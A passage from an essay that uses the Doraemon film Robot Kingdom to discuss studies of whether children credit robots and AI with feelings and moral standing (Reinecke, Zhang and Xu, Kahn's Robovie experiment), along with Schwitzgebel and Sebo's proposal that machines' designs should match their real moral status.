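| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Hurt by Matt | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The children credited the robot with about as much agency as the boy, but less experience. The paper later describes them as "denying" that robots have experience, but that is too strong, because their rating of 1.75 is close to "a little bit". The adults came much closer to denying it. A parent and a small child watching *Robot Kingdom* together may therefore start with quite different ideas of what Robby has to lose.

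Children rated the toy bear's hurt at 2.04, slightly more than "a little bit", so some of them were probably playing along with the story rather than saying what they believed. The difference between the boy's and the robot's ratings narrowly missed statistical significance, but with only about 40 children per character, that is weak evidence that children think a push hurts a robot as much as a boy.

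The ages in that experiment were too unevenly spread to show how beliefs change with age. The researchers therefore ran another with 148 children aged 5 to 10. Each child judged all three characters and was asked whether it was okay for Matt to behave as he did. The children found it a bit more okay to mistreat the robot than the boy, but this difference was only about a quarter as large as the one between the boy and the bear. Older children credited the robot with less mental life, and the drop was steeper for experience than for agency. They were also more willing to excuse what Matt did to the robot.

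Children who thought a character could feel little tended to find mistreating it more acceptable, and how much agency they thought it had made less difference. If these children are typical, removing a robot's emotions takes away what most makes children care how people treat it. But this is only a correlation, and some children may stop caring about robots first and then decide that robots don't feel much.

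Reinecke and her co-authors also tested whether children would give anything up for a robot. They gave 151 children four tokens at a time, which the children could keep to get a prize or share with a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Older children gave relatively less to the robot, the bear and the rock. On average, the boy and the robot each received more than the rock, and no other differences between recipients were reliable. Some children gave tokens even to the rock, perhaps because an experimenter was watching, so giving tokens in this game is not good evidence that a child believes the recipient has moral standing.

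None of these experiments covers the choice that killed Jeanne's father. Reinecke and colleagues leave open what children think when protecting a robot conflicts with protecting a human.

### Protecting AI because it is useful

In *Empathy or Utility*, Zhang and Xu (2025) had 80 children aged 4 to 8 tell stories with a randomly assigned human or AI partner, then asked them how they should treat the partner and why. Children in both groups thought they should treat their partner well. Those with a human partner cited the person's needs and feelings, while those with an AI wanted to keep it useful and denied that it had feelings or basic physical needs.

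That reason would protect robots much less in Jeanne's kingdom. It counts against smashing Robby or leaving him out to rust, but not against sending him to the factory, since he can still farm when he comes back. A child who valued robots only for their usefulness could even side with the queen if a robot's feelings got in the way of its work.

Both 2025 studies found that children think they should treat machines fairly well. The studies differ on whether children think machines have feelings, and the children's ages make the difference harder to explain. Reinecke and colleagues found that younger children were more likely to think robots have feelings. But in the other study, the children who told stories with an AI denied that it had feelings, even though they were all eight or under.

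The machines probably explain part of the difference. Drew the robot had a humanlike body and a name, and the children heard about him only because someone was being nasty to him. It is unclear whether the AI storyteller had a body. Bodies matter to children. *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015) studied 120 children, aged 8 to 9 or 14 to 15, who saw someone use a book to hit either a humanoid robot or a similar on-screen character. The children were more likely to think it morally wrong to hit the robot, and the younger group objected more in both cases.

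But a robot's body can't be the whole explanation. In *The Minds That Matter*, every robot had the same humanoid body, and children still saw a robot as more like themselves if it had at least one kind of humanlike mental capacity. So children's judgement depends on what they hear about a machine as well as what they see. A story in which someone calls Drew a mean name may suggest that Drew has feelings to hurt.

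The two studies also asked different questions. Reinecke and colleagues asked whether mistreating Drew was okay but didn't ask for reasons, and they acknowledge that some children may have been thinking of a robot's value to somebody else. If asked why, some children might have answered that Matt could break an expensive robot. That would bring the moral judgements in the two studies closer together, but it wouldn't explain the ratings for fear and happiness.

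Children may also hold both views at once. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of 35 studies, lists "paradoxical social and moral responses" and "dual consciousness about the chatbots" among its findings. The type of machine and the wording of the task probably both contributed. To separate their effects, researchers would need to ask the same children both sets of questions about the same machine.

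### Robovie in the closet

An older experiment is closer to the film, because the children saw a robot protest. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) introduced 90 children, aged 9, 12 and 15, to Robovie, a humanoid robot from Japan. Robovie showed each child an aquarium, played I Spy and asked for a hug. During the next round of the game, an experimenter came in, told Robovie that nobody needed it any more and led it to a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair, that the experimenter had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of being alone in the dark. A hidden person was controlling the robot, but when an interviewer suggested this, 81% of the children rejected the idea.

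In the interviews, 60% of the children said that Robovie had feelings and 77% that it could be their friend. Just over half (54%) said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, while 98% said the same of a person and none said it of a broom. Most (88%) agreed with Robovie's complaint about its interrupted turn. Yet only 14% said that a person can't own Robovie, and 11% that a person can't sell it. A third would let it vote in US presidential elections, and 42% would pay it for teaching all day. The 15-year-olds were the least sympathetic, with 37% objecting to the closet, compared with 70% of the 12-year-olds.

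Similarly, the film's robots get their feelings back but apparently no pay, vote or freedom from owners. Most of these children would probably have accepted that outcome, and few would have minded Doraemon returning robots to a shop. The comparison is loose, however, because nobody asked the children whether it would be all right to remove Robovie's feelings.

Children who believed that Robovie had feelings didn't always grant it rights. When Kahn and colleagues grouped the 90 children by their answers, 28 rated Robovie highly as a mental and social being but only moderately as a moral one. Another eight rated it highly as a moral being and lower on the other two scales.

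The figures on ownership are uncertain. When the interviewer asked the children to imagine aliens finding Robovie on an Earth with no people, 72% objected to the aliens making it their servant, and 63% objected to them selling it. Perhaps children make an exception for human owners. But the wording also changed. "Can a person sell Robovie?" might be a question about what is legal or possible, whereas the interviewer asked whether it was "all right" for the aliens to sell it.

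Hardly any of the children behaved like Nobita, who confronts a queen. The researchers recorded only a handful reacting aloud to the closet scene, with remarks such as "Woah!" The others may well have disapproved in silence, since interrupting an adult in a laboratory takes courage, but disapproval in an interview does not reliably show who would have helped Robovie.

### Emotions that fit the machine

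Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose designing each artificial being so that people's emotional reactions fit its real capacities and moral standing. A mere tool with a cute face that inspires deep empathy breaks this rule. So does a machine in a bland box that has a human range of feelings and longs to live, but can only display a prompt to confirm its deletion.

Poko fits the rule well, since he looks like a child and loves his mother like one. The factory violates it, because Robby comes home with the same body and the same place in the girl's affections, but without any feelings. If Jeanne is worried that people care too much about robots, her decree makes the problem worse, because people now care about robots that can't feel anything.

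Two of the philosophers' imaginary video games resemble the decree. In one, the characters are sentient and happy, but players assume the characters feel nothing. Schwitzgebel and Sebo think it would be perverse to fix the mismatch by removing the characters' sentience, since that would wipe out a happy population. In the other, the characters suffer. Even then, the philosophers argue, the makers should ordinarily end the suffering rather than get rid of the characters. Robby, who used to take breaks to play ball, is much more like the happy characters.

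They are less sure whether such a change destroys an existing being or only prevents a future one. If it does destroy someone, whether that wrongs them may depend on whether they have an interest in surviving or in staying psychologically the same. The kingdom's robots appear to have that interest, since they try hard to avoid the factory.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the policy presupposes someone can assess a machine's moral standing with reasonable confidence. In Jeanne's kingdom everyone knows that the robots feel, but real designers can't be certain that their machines do. Schwitzgebel and Sebo answer that a design should reflect this uncertainty. For example, a chatbot could explain why experts disagree about its moral standing, and designers could give more expressive faces and voices to systems that are more likely to matter morally.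 That is sensible, but designers would still have to estimate the odds, and experts disagree about those too.

The policy doesn't settle how far a robot's rights extend. Schwitzgebel and Garza first suggested the policy in 2015, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They also argue there that people would probably owe the AIs they create more than they owe human strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children. By that standard, the kingdom owes its robots more than the return of their feelings.

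A robot may be owed more than happiness. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, discusses Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is completely content when she looks back on her years of serving a girl. He worries about a world with a master race and "a race of self-abnegating slaves". If Robby's makers built him to enjoy farm work, any delight Robby feels at returning to the farm with his feelings restored doesn't show that the arrangement is fair.

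Schwitzgebel and Sebo's rule allows for crying when Doraemon and Maria say goodbye, because they make an exception for fiction as long as people's ordinary attitudes return when the story ends. They are stricter about products, and suggest that the state should perhaps ban selling children machines that prompt misplaced emotions.

There appears to be no study of *Robot Kingdom*'s viewers, so it is unknown whether the film has any lasting effect on what children think about robots. The experiments on children's beliefs are no substitute, because Reinecke and colleagues collected their data only in the United States and Canada, and Kahn and colleagues recruited through the University of Washington. Japanese children may differ, since Japanese media have often portrayed robots as heroes. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* gives Doraemon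 as an example.

The closest audience study is *Instilling Positive Values Among Children Through the Animated Program ‘Doraemon’* (Aragon, Conoza and colleagues, 2008), which used a questionnaire and group discussions with pupils in grades 4 to 6 at Trinity University of Asia, in the Philippines. The pupils could empathise with the main characters, and the programme let them reflect on how they would behave in the same situations. But the study examined the programme's influence on their values in general, not what they think people owe robots.
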